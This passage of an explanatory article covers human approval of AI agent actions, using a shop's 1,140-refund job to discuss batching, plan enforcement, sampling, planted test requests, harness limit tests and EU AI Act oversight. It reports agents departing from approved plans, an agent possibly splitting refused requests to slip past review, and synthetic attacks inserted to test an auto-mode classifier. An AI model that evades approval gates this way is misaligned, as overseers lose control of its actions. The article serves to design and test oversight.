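
Writing *A* is the difficult part in practice. The researchers specified these outcomes by hand, and someone who forgets a legitimate side effect will block correct work. For their largest test, with 206 tasks, they used saved results from earlier correct runs, which a shop wouldn't have for a job it hasn't done before. The refund job is fairly easy to specify, since each order should lead to one payment, one ledger entry and one standard notice.

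EffectMatch can't cancel a payment that an outside company has already processed. When it uses an outside service, it restricts the request beforehand, checks what it can of the result afterwards, and blocks further work if the result is wrong or unclear. The shop can do the same with its payment processor. After each batch, the harness compares the processor's list of refunds with the approved list, excluding the orders it skipped, and doesn't start another batch until the two match.

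The shop shouldn't use the approval log for this comparison. When Inspect supervises an agent that runs its own tools, for example, the log shows that a call was allowed but not that it ran. The agent's report isn't enough either. UT Austin's lecture recommends a receipt that records the approval, the conditions checked at execution and the effects observed afterwards. For a refund, the receipt should include the processor's reference number so an employee can look up the payment if a customer says the money never arrived.

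## Handling jobs too large for one approval

The refund screen summarizes 1,140 refunds in about a dozen lines, but the reviewer is unlikely to read the full list behind the link. Many legitimate jobs are too large for a reviewer to read in full, such as renaming 10,000 files or writing to every customer after a data leak. The harness can refuse such a job and require a narrower one, or split it into batches. It can also enforce the bounds of an approved plan, run a small pilot first, or have someone inspect a sample. Each option has a weakness, so a large job usually needs several of them.

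### Refusing the job or splitting it

Refusing a request works when the job is larger than it needs to be. The agent's first request covered 61,000 orders, and refusing it led to a request for the right 1,200 customers. Code reviewers apply a similar rule to AI-written pull requests. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners, who were willing to review such work if it had a limited scope, evidence that it worked, and a person accountable for it.

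But refusing a request can't make the job smaller when all of the work is necessary. The shop owes money to all 1,200 customers, and an agent that is repeatedly refused may split its request into whatever pieces get through.

Suppose the shop splits the 1,140 refunds into batches of 20, which a person can read line by line. That makes 57 batches, and the 36 refunds above $100 bring the total to 93 decisions. Under Turan's formula for a reviewer with a capacity of 25, her average reliability would be 59%, because she would be too tired to read the later batches properly. Using batches of 280 after a small pilot would reduce the total to 41 decisions and raise her reliability under the formula to 94%. But nobody reads 280 lines closely, so large batches need checks that don't depend on reading every line.

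Splitting a job can also hide a problem that is visible only in the whole. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) points out that an organisation may allow two steps separately but forbid them together. An employee might be allowed to draft payment instructions and to approve payments, but not to do both for the same payment. A sequence of actions therefore needs its own limits, like the shop's $45,000 ceiling.

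Where a job is split also matters, because the job may stop there. The shop can stop after any refund without harming the others, but if it stopped halfway through moving its customer records to a new database, it would have two incomplete databases.

### What happened when code reviewers got more work

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

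The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The median size of a pull request also rose, from 35 to 61 changed lines.

The company reversed merged changes no more often than before, and automated review grew from about 19% of pull requests to 84%, so less careful human review may not have let more bad code through. But reversals are a coarse measure of quality, and these are trends at one company, not experimental results. They do show that people can absorb a larger workload by looking less closely, which is the risk of splitting a job into many requests.

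*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern across 224 organisations. Among the contributors who merged the most, the share of pull requests formally reviewed by another person fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Review rates were typically lower for AI-written pull requests, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. How much one person produces may therefore matter more than whether AI wrote the code.

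Adding an AI reviewer may not be enough to help people keep up with reviews. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Those who used AI for review didn't report less difficulty keeping up. The strategies developers found most helpful included support from the organisation and moving work back to the code's author, for example by adding a check before submission. For an agent, moving work back to the author means correcting as much as possible before a person sees the request.

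### Approving a plan and enforcing it

Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one about the whole job. Wang and colleagues describe how Devin, a coding agent, asks people to approve its plan and later the finished pull request. People reject plans much more often than they reject single commands.

Many people read plans quickly. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners, six of whom skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or approved them with little scrutiny. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result. Relying on later checks or reversal can be sensible for code but not for refunds.

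Felder and colleagues built a tool that separates the assumptions an agent has checked from those it asserts without checking, and lets the user object to each one. In a study with 16 developers, participants reported more control than with the planning modes of Claude Code and Codex, but took longer to review.

A plausible plan can also mislead people who do read it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an AI agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. Involving users in planning and execution helped them repair poor plans and correct errors. But it didn't lead them to trust the agent only when it was right, and in some tasks their involvement made the plan worse.

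An approved plan is only text unless software enforces it. One practitioner interviewed for *Waypoint* saw an agent explain the requirements correctly and then omit some of them. Felder and colleagues also cite an analysis of 16,991 runs in which programming agents often departed from the plans they had been told to follow. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), approving a plan in Claude Code also selects the permission mode for the work that follows, which can be auto mode. A user who thinks they are only agreeing to the plan may also be switching off most later prompts.

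*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the plan with software. A model writes the plan as a small program containing tool calls and the conditions for making them. Before any tool runs, a verifier checks that every call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every possible path follows the organisation's rules. In one example, the verifier rejects a plan to cancel an airline booking because it checks when the customer made the booking but not whether they have already flown. Another rule requires the refund amount to come from a lookup of the booking, so the agent can't make it up.

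Soteria normally uses the verified plan only as guidance, so the agent can depart from it. A monitor therefore checks each call against the same rules and blocks violations. There is also a strict mode that permits only the plan's steps. In tests on 207 tasks with four models, no calls broke the rules, but the monitor is designed to ensure that, so the completion rate is more informative. Agents using Soteria completed, on average, 1.7 times as many tasks as those using the best alternative, partly because they could use the plan to continue after a block. People still have to check the rules, because a model drafts them from policy documents.

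### What the plan fixes and what it leaves open

Armesto and Kolb call the set of actions that an agent may take without asking again a delegation envelope. In simplified notation:

*D* = { *a* : *σ*(*a*) ∧ *ε*(*a*) ∧ *π*(*a*) ∧ *ι*(*a*) }

An action *a* is inside the envelope *D* only if it fits the task (*σ*), relies on permitted evidence (*ε*), uses a permitted method (*π*) and falls within the agent's authority (*ι*). The agent acts freely inside the envelope and asks at the boundary. Outside it, the agent refers the decision to someone else or does nothing. Armesto and Kolb propose this as a framework and haven't tested it.

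For the refunds, the plan has to fix the orders, the amount for each, the payment method, the records that count as evidence and the conditions for stopping. It can leave the agent free to choose how it searches the records or words its final report. When something unexpected happens, the harness responds like this:

| Event during the job | Response |
|---|---|
| Staff have already refunded an order | Skip it and report the change |
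| The agent finds another double charge | Leave it out until an employee extends the list |
| The agent proposes store credit instead | Refuse, and require a new plan |
| A payment times out with an unknown result | Pause until the processor confirms what happened |

Armesto and Kolb show that tightening any of the four conditions cannot add an action to the envelope. A revision that gives the agent a new tool or role can add actions, so it needs approval even if it also tightens some rules.

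An action inside the envelope may still be held or refused. In an example from *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an agent may place orders worth up to $10,000. An $8,000 order has to wait if it lacks a required compliance clearance, and the system refuses it if someone has withdrawn the clearance.

### Why reversibility decides the width

A broad approval lets an agent repeat a mistake many times before anyone looks. If the user can undo the work, the mistake mainly wastes time. So a person can approve renaming 10,000 files in a staged copy all at once, but sending 10,000 emails needs a narrower approval.

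In Armesto and Kolb's travel example, an agent may put a fare on hold but needs approval to buy the ticket. They also propose a version of the envelope for cases where software has to estimate whether the four conditions are met, with more severe actions requiring higher confidence. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, lists reversibility as one of five criteria for deciding how much autonomy to allow. The others are the consequences, the time pressure, how easily someone can verify the work and how exposed it is to attackers.

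How large a batch of payments one approval can cover depends on how much of the money the shop could recover. If it could reliably recover half of any mistaken payments, a $20,000 batch would have the same worst-case loss as a $10,000 batch with no recovery. The shop's limit assumes it recovers nothing.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that irreversible financial transfers need extra confirmation even when a user has authorised an agent to act for them. Confirming every refund separately would exhaust the shop's reviewer, so confirming each batch is a compromise.

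### When to check during a job

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested whether people should check an agent's work during a task or only at the end. They first watched eight people use real agents. When a result looked wrong, participants usually searched the history for the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid everything from that point.

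The researchers used this pattern to build a model that schedules confirmations. Each check takes time, but a later check leaves more steps to search and redo if something has gone wrong. The model picks the schedule with the lowest expected total time. The schedule includes more checks when the agent is less reliable. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without an error only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

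In the main experiment, 48 participants supervised a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person tried both approaches, checks during the task and a check at the end. Checks during the task cut the average completion time by 13.54%, from about 265 seconds to 229. Thirty-nine participants preferred them, seven preferred a check at the end, and two had no preference.

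Checking during the task saved about 29% of the time when the agent made its mistake early and about 2% when the mistake came in the middle, but took 4.5% longer when it came late. Individual checks were 38% quicker on average because participants had to consider only the latest steps.

This is good evidence for an early check, but it doesn't measure safety. The model counted only time, and the simulated agent could redo work it got wrong. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so people had more reason to look carefully than they would with a reliable agent. For irreversible work, the case for checking early is stronger than these times suggest.

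### What a sample can find

Inspecting a sample takes much less effort than inspecting everything, and simple arithmetic shows what it is likely to miss. If a share *p* of the refunds is wrong and errors are independent, the chance of finding at least one in *n* checks is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Setting this to 95% gives the number of checks needed:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up

| Share of refunds that are wrong | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance that a pilot of 20 contains none |
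|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 12% |
| 5% | 59 | 36% |
| 1% | 299 | 82% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 98% |

A pilot of 20 refunds with no errors is weak evidence that the rest are correct. If 14% of all the refunds were wrong, a random sample of 20 would still have about a 5% chance of containing no errors. In a job of 1,140 refunds, a 14% error rate would mean about 160 mistaken refunds.

The formula treats the sample as a tiny part of a huge collection. For a list of 1,140 orders with 11 errors, about 270 checks are enough, rather than 299. Sampling is much less useful if only one order is wrong. A sample of 299 would have a 26% chance of including it, and the shop would have to inspect 1,083 orders for a 95% chance of finding it.

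The orders also have to be a random sample of the whole list. The first 20 may share a date or a price range and miss a fault that affects only other orders. The harness should draw the sample, because an agent might choose the orders that are easiest to process.

The person checking may also miss errors in the sample. Yan's participants blocked roughly 60% of overreach when they approved each action. If the checker likewise recognises only 60% of errors, finding a 1% error rate takes 498 checks instead of 299, assuming they don't get tired.

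Instead of sampling at random, reviewers can inspect the items most likely to need attention. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, tried this with 33,707 pull requests written by coding agents. They defined high-effort requests as the top fifth by number of reviews and comments, then trained a model to predict them from features such as patch size and file types. Reviewing only the 20% that the model ranked highest would cover 69% of the high-effort requests, compared with about 20% for a random sample of the same size.

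The model's ranking was less accurate on repositories it hadn't seen in training. It also missed some small changes that looked safe but stalled when the agent couldn't handle subjective feedback. More importantly, Dao and colleagues predict how much work a pull request will cause, not whether it contains a defect. A pull request can attract many comments without being dangerous, and a one-line change can do serious damage.

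Sampling can find common errors, but rare, severe ones need validation and hard limits, which cover every refund. If one of the 1,140 refunds were for $9,000 by mistake, a sample would probably miss it, but the $500 limit would stop it. A sample can also reveal gaps in the validator, such as the one with instalments.

### The refunds, from pilot to last batch

The shop splits the 1,140 refunds into a pilot of 20 and four batches of 280. The refunds average $30, so the pilot totals about $600 and each batch about $8,400, which is below the $10,000 ceiling. The harness draws the pilot at random from the whole list.

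Before the reviewer approves the pilot, a colleague compares all 20 orders with the full customer records. Before each later batch, the colleague checks 15 random orders from it. The colleague does these checks before payment, so the reviewer can concentrate on the approvals.

If the error rate is the same throughout the job and the colleague recognises every error, the chance of having found at least one grows like this:

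| Before approving | Orders checked so far | Chance of finding an error if 5% are wrong | Chance if 1% are wrong | Already paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 20 | 64% | 18% | $0 |
| Batch 1 | 35 | 83% | 30% | $600 |
| Batch 2 | 50 | 92% | 39% | $9,000 |
| Batch 3 | 65 | 96% | 48% | $17,400 |
| Batch 4 | 80 | 98% | 55% | $25,800 |

Paying the pilot refunds tests what the records can't show in advance, such as whether the money goes out only once and whether the customer notice has the right name and amount. A fault that affects every refund will almost certainly appear in the pilot and cost at most about $600. The shop waits an hour after the pilot and after each of the first three batches. Some problems take longer to appear, since a bank may return a payment days later, but the agent's 24-hour permission would expire before then.

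The harness stops the job and doesn't offer the next batch if any of these things happens:

- The colleague finds a refund that the shop doesn't owe.
- The processor's list of payments differs from the approved list, apart from skipped orders.
- The final check before payment would drop more than 2 orders from the pilot or more than 20 from a batch.
- The processor rejects more than 2 refunds in the pilot or 14 in a batch.
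- A customer reports receiving the same refund twice.

One mistaken $30 refund is a small loss, but the same error may affect other refunds, and the shop can't tell how many until someone finds the cause. The agent can help investigate, but only an employee can restart the job. If the shop changes the validator or the refund tool, it runs a new pilot, because the earlier refunds tested the old version.

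The reviewer can also stop the job by rejecting a batch. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. On the shop's screen, she therefore specifies whether she objects to particular orders or to how the agent is handling the refunds. If she objects only to particular orders, she removes them; otherwise, the remaining batches stop too.

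During each hour's wait, she can decide on some of the 36 refunds above $100. If she reviews at most five in each of the four gaps, she reaches the last batch by her 25th decision, which is within the capacity Turan's model assumes. She then has at least 16 individual refunds left, each worth far less than a batch.

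## Testing whether approval works

The refund plan depends on the reviewer noticing a bad batch and the harness enforcing every limit. The shop can test the reviewer by adding bad requests to her queue that can't run even if she approves them, then counting how many she rejects. It can test the harness by sending it requests that should fail and confirming that they do.

### Planting bad requests

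Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers is a useful model because it changed only the text on the screen, so a wrong answer did no damage. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends similar tests on systems in use, with either invented failures or replays of past near misses. Whoever invents a failure already knows the right answer, but for a replay someone has to work it out first, with plenty of time. The shop can then compare that answer with what reviewers decide under their normal workload.

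The planted requests should be ones the automatic checks could plausibly let through. For example, a batch's total might not match the payment processor's figures, a message might contain another customer's address, or a refund might be for an order the customer paid in two instalments. Employees should agree on the right answer to each request beforehand. The AI personas in *Oversight Has a Capacity* often disagreed about what was risky, and a test built on disputed cases would partly measure whether the reviewer shares the test writer's opinions.

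The harness keeps the list of planted requests where neither the reviewer nor the agent can see it. If the reviewer approves one, the harness records her answer and discards the request. If a planted request got through anyway, the processor would reject it because its order number is invented. Planted requests don't count towards the $45,000 ceiling, so tests don't use up money meant for real refunds.

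For each planted request, the shop records the type of fault, the number of orders, the amount, and how many decisions the reviewer had already made in that session. It also records how many good requests she rejects, because a reviewer who rejected every request would catch every planted one.

These tests cover only the requests that reach her. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes placing flaws throughout the agents' work and measuring the share that neither automated monitors nor people find. It reports that dedicated human safety reviewers at frontier AI companies see less than 0.01% of agent activity, so a test of those reviewers alone would leave out nearly all of that activity. The shop can run this wider test by replacing some of the agent's requests with bad ones before validation. It can't multiply the validator's miss rate by the reviewer's to get the overall rate,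 because both may miss the same requests, as Anthropic's classifier and testers often did.

### What reviewers should know about the tests

Airports have long tested their security officers this way. Software adds images of bombs, guns and knives to the X-rays of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When an officer reports a threat, the software shows whether it was a test. If it was, the officer inspects the bag again without the added image.

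*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests on 728 officers at a European airport. The officers knew the airport was monitoring them. Those who scored better also found more of the real prohibited items that auditors tried to smuggle past them, so the scores reflect useful skill. But the scores overstated how well officers detected real items, because they found only 79% of them, a lower rate than for the added images.

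One reason may be that some tests are easy to recognise. Officers in earlier research judged about a third of the images unrealistic. Scores at the airport Buser and colleagues studied rose over four years, but it is unclear from the data whether the officers improved or became familiar with the images. The shop should therefore build planted requests with the same software as real ones and replace them regularly.

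Reviewers should know that tests take place, what the shop records and how it will use the results, but not which requests are planted. Secret tests could damage trust once someone discovers them, and the airport results suggest that tests can be informative even when people expect them. *Human review*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), also lists "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information, as an option.

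Knowing about tests can still change how people decide. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) asked volunteers to find simulated tumours in images. Real targets appeared in 4% of the images, but added test images raised the share with a target to 44%, and the volunteers knew this. In the more realistic of two experiments, they found more targets than with two readers per image, but also raised more false alarms. They had become more willing to report a tumour, but not clearly better at recognising one.

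Rare targets have the opposite effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, though their ability to tell targets from other items hardly changed. The shift was larger in studies that gave feedback after every item, perhaps because nearly all the feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. These were visual searches, and smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the size of the shift may not carry over to refund requests. But the shop has good reason to give feedback on the planted requests at the end of a session instead of confirming each correct approval.

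A planting rate of about 3% would be similar to the airport's. At that rate, the billing case, with its 41 decisions, would get one planted request. Adding 30 to the same job would make 42% of the reviewer's requests bad, and she would soon expect them. At 3%, the shop needs about 1,000 requests to collect 30 tests, which could take months. Practice sessions with recorded jobs could give results sooner, but they don't show how she works on an ordinary day.

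### Reading a result of 24 out of 30

Suppose the reviewer catches 24 of 30 planted requests over several months, or 80%. One way to calculate a 95% interval for her underlying catch rate is Wilson's formula:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is 0.8, *n* is 30, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.766 ± 0.139, or roughly 63% to 90%. Breaking the same 30 tests down by size and position leaves fewer tests in each group, and the intervals for batches and later decisions are much wider:

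| Planted requests | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24 of 30 | 80% | 63% to 90% |
| Single refunds | 14 of 15 | 93% | 70% to 99% |
| Batches | 10 of 15 | 67% | 42% to 85% |
| First 25 decisions in a session | 16 of 18 | 89% | 67% to 97% |
| Later decisions | 8 of 12 | 67% | 39% to 86% |

The shop can conclude that she catches most of the planted requests and falls short of a 95% target. It can't conclude that she is worse at batches, because a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six. If she caught 27 of the next 30, that could be luck too. Estimating a catch rate near 80% to within five percentage points takes about 250 tests.

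Nor do 30 tests show which of two reviewers is better. Buser and colleagues measure this with reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. They found that it grows with the number of tests according to the Spearman–Brown formula:

*r*₂ = *k* *r*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*₁)

*r*₁ is the reliability of the original test, and *r*₂ is the reliability of a test *k* times as long. In the first half-year of the airport's data, 93 tests per officer gave a reliability of 0.7. For 30 tests, *k* is 30/93, which gives a reliability of about 0.43, so more than half the variation in scores would be due to chance.

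Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if the results have consequences for a person, such as compulsory training. Reaching that took 159 to 324 tests per officer, depending on the half-year. Refund reviewers may differ from each other more or less than airport officers do, but the shop clearly shouldn't discipline anyone over six misses. It can still review the six requests to find out what should have been more obvious on the screen.

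The interval accounts only for chance. If the planted requests are easier to recognise than real mistakes, her true catch rate could be below 63%, and running more tests like this one would not reveal it.

### Testing the limits and bindings

The harness should give the same result for the same request every time, so one well-chosen test on each side of a limit is informative. The shop should send the test requests straight to the harness, because an agent may rarely attempt one, as in the Skilder refund-limit test.

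The validator takes refund amounts from the ledger, so the tests need a separate ledger with invented charges and a test account at the payment processor. These are the expected results:

| What the test varies | Harness accepts | Harness refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Largest refund in a batch | $100.00 | $100.01 |
| One refund submitted separately | $500.00 | $500.01, $0 or −$5,000 |
| Total of a batch | $10,000.00 | $10,000.01 |
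| New batch when the job has already paid $36,600 | $8,400.00 | $8,400.01 |
| Number of refunds in the job | 1,200 | 1,201 |
| Age of the approval when the batch starts | 14 minutes 59 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Contents of the batch after approval | No change | One order number or amount changed |
| Number of times a batch uses its approval | Once | Twice |
| Orders in a batch that staff refunded after approval | 20, which it skips | 21, which stops the whole batch |

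In the first five rows, "accepts" means that the harness holds the request for the reviewer. In the others, it pays the approved refunds.

Another test submits six batches of $8,400 without paying any of them. The harness should reserve $42,000 for the first five and refuse the sixth, which would bring the total to $50,400. If four batches are waiting and the tester sends two more at the same time, the harness should accept only one. Issuing some of the money as store credit shouldn't change the result.

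After each refusal, the tester checks the processor's test account as well as the error message, since a harness could report an error after the refund had gone through. The shop repeats the tests after every software update and whenever someone changes a permission rule. It should also run them with the refund tool on the allow list, because being on the list can let a tool bypass some checks.

Passing all these tests shows that the software enforces the shop's numbers, but not that the numbers are sensible. An AI reviewer needs a different kind of test, because its answers can vary and it has no fixed number to test just above and below. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve auto mode, then Apollo tested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. The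 improved version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the earlier version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. That result looks somewhat better than it should because it includes attacks that Anthropic had used to make the improvements. A team with an AI reviewer should likewise keep some test cases away from whoever adjusts it.

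### Routine measures

Planted requests are too few to reveal a problem quickly, so the shop also needs measures that it can collect every day. Each of them can be misleading by itself:

| Measure | How it can mislead | Pattern to look for | Likely fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | It is high when most requests are good | High approval rate, low catch rate | Reviewer approves by habit | Send fewer requests and show their effects |
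| Decision time | It includes time away from the desk | Batches take no longer than single refunds | Reviewer ignores the details of batches | Put unusual orders first on the screen |
| Requests per reviewer | A daily average hides busy hours | Catch rate falls late in busy sessions | Too many requests | Pause less urgent jobs or add a reviewer |
| Share refused by validation | A low share can mean good requests or a broken check | Share drops to zero after an update | Calls skip the validator | Restore the check and rerun the limit tests |
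| Limit increases | Each one may be reasonable | Several increases, none reversed | Limit was too low, or temporary increases never ended | Recalculate the limit and add end dates |
| Use of bypass modes | It leaves out broad allow rules | Bypass use rises with the number of prompts | Too many routine prompts | Replace bypass with narrow permissions |

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and tracking how long requests wait. If requests exceed that maximum, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. They warn that reviewers can be overloaded long before a mistake gets through, so an absence of incidents is weak evidence that reviewers are coping.

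Counting only sessions in bypass mode misses users whose rules let the agent run almost any command without approval. As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule that allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules that allowed interpreters such as Python. Those rules permit nearly as much, because an interpreter can run almost any program.

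People can approve more actions automatically and still supervise the agent. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users did more automatic approving but also interrupted the agent more often. The shop should therefore look at what people do after switching off prompts before concluding that they have stopped paying attention.

### What Article 14 requires

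Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The shop's refund agent probably isn't in this category, but an agent that assesses loan applications could be.

According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must build them in or identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

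- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias, the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

An approval gate helps a person override an agent, but it doesn't cover every oversight measure listed in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The list also includes a stop button, and Summer Yue's messages telling her agent to stop were no substitute for one. Article 14 sets no minimum share of bad requests that reviewers must catch, and it requires only that they be aware of automation bias. The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that awareness alone may not help much. Testing reviewers with planted requests isn't one of the listed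 measures, but it gives a company some evidence of whether its oversight is effective.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) calls pausing for approval a direct way to implement Article 14, but argues that sending every action to a person would satisfy the article's wording while defeating its purpose. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) doubts that the requirements fit agents well, because they assume a degree of control that is hard to establish in practice. It also notes that deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A reviewer who can reject a batch but can't stop the job may not have enough authority.

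The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and credit assessment.
- **2 August 2028** for AI built into regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices and machinery.

Papers from early 2026, including *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give August 2026 as the start date for the EU rules. That was correct when they appeared, but the EU has since postponed the rules in Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reports.

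### What a log of approvals proves

The AI Act sets separate duties for record-keeping (Article 12) and human oversight (Article 14). *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a simple log can meet part of the record-keeping duty and still fail to show that effective oversight was possible. A more structured record can support the conclusion that it was possible, but keeping that record doesn't fulfil the oversight duty.

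Suppose the shop's log records that the reviewer approved a batch at 10:42, along with the batch's fingerprint. If the log is intact, it proves that someone using her account approved that exact batch at that time, but not that she read the screen, that the figures were correct or that she had enough time to review the batch.

Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a signed record that links a code change to the agent sessions behind it. They explain that a valid signature shows who produced the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is complete or true. It also can't stop someone from deleting the whole record. In their example, the same person is listed as the owner of the work and as its reviewer. That may be acceptable, but an auditor would want to know whether anyone else had reviewed the work.

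Regulators can also examine how a recorded decision was made. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a recruiting manager trained to review every candidate's score. The manager only glances at candidates with a "red" score before rejecting them. The ICO considers these rejections solely automated decisions, although a person made each one. A log of the manager's clicks would look the same as a log of careful decisions.

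The shop can make its log more useful by saving the screen exactly as the reviewer saw it and recording whether she opened the list of orders and how long she took. The ICO advises organisations to record why a person overrides an AI decision. Catch rates from the same months give some idea of how carefully she was working, though they can't show whether she read a particular batch.

The approval log also has no entry for a refund that never passed through the gate. To find these refunds, the shop has to start with the processor's list of payments and look for a matching approval for each one.
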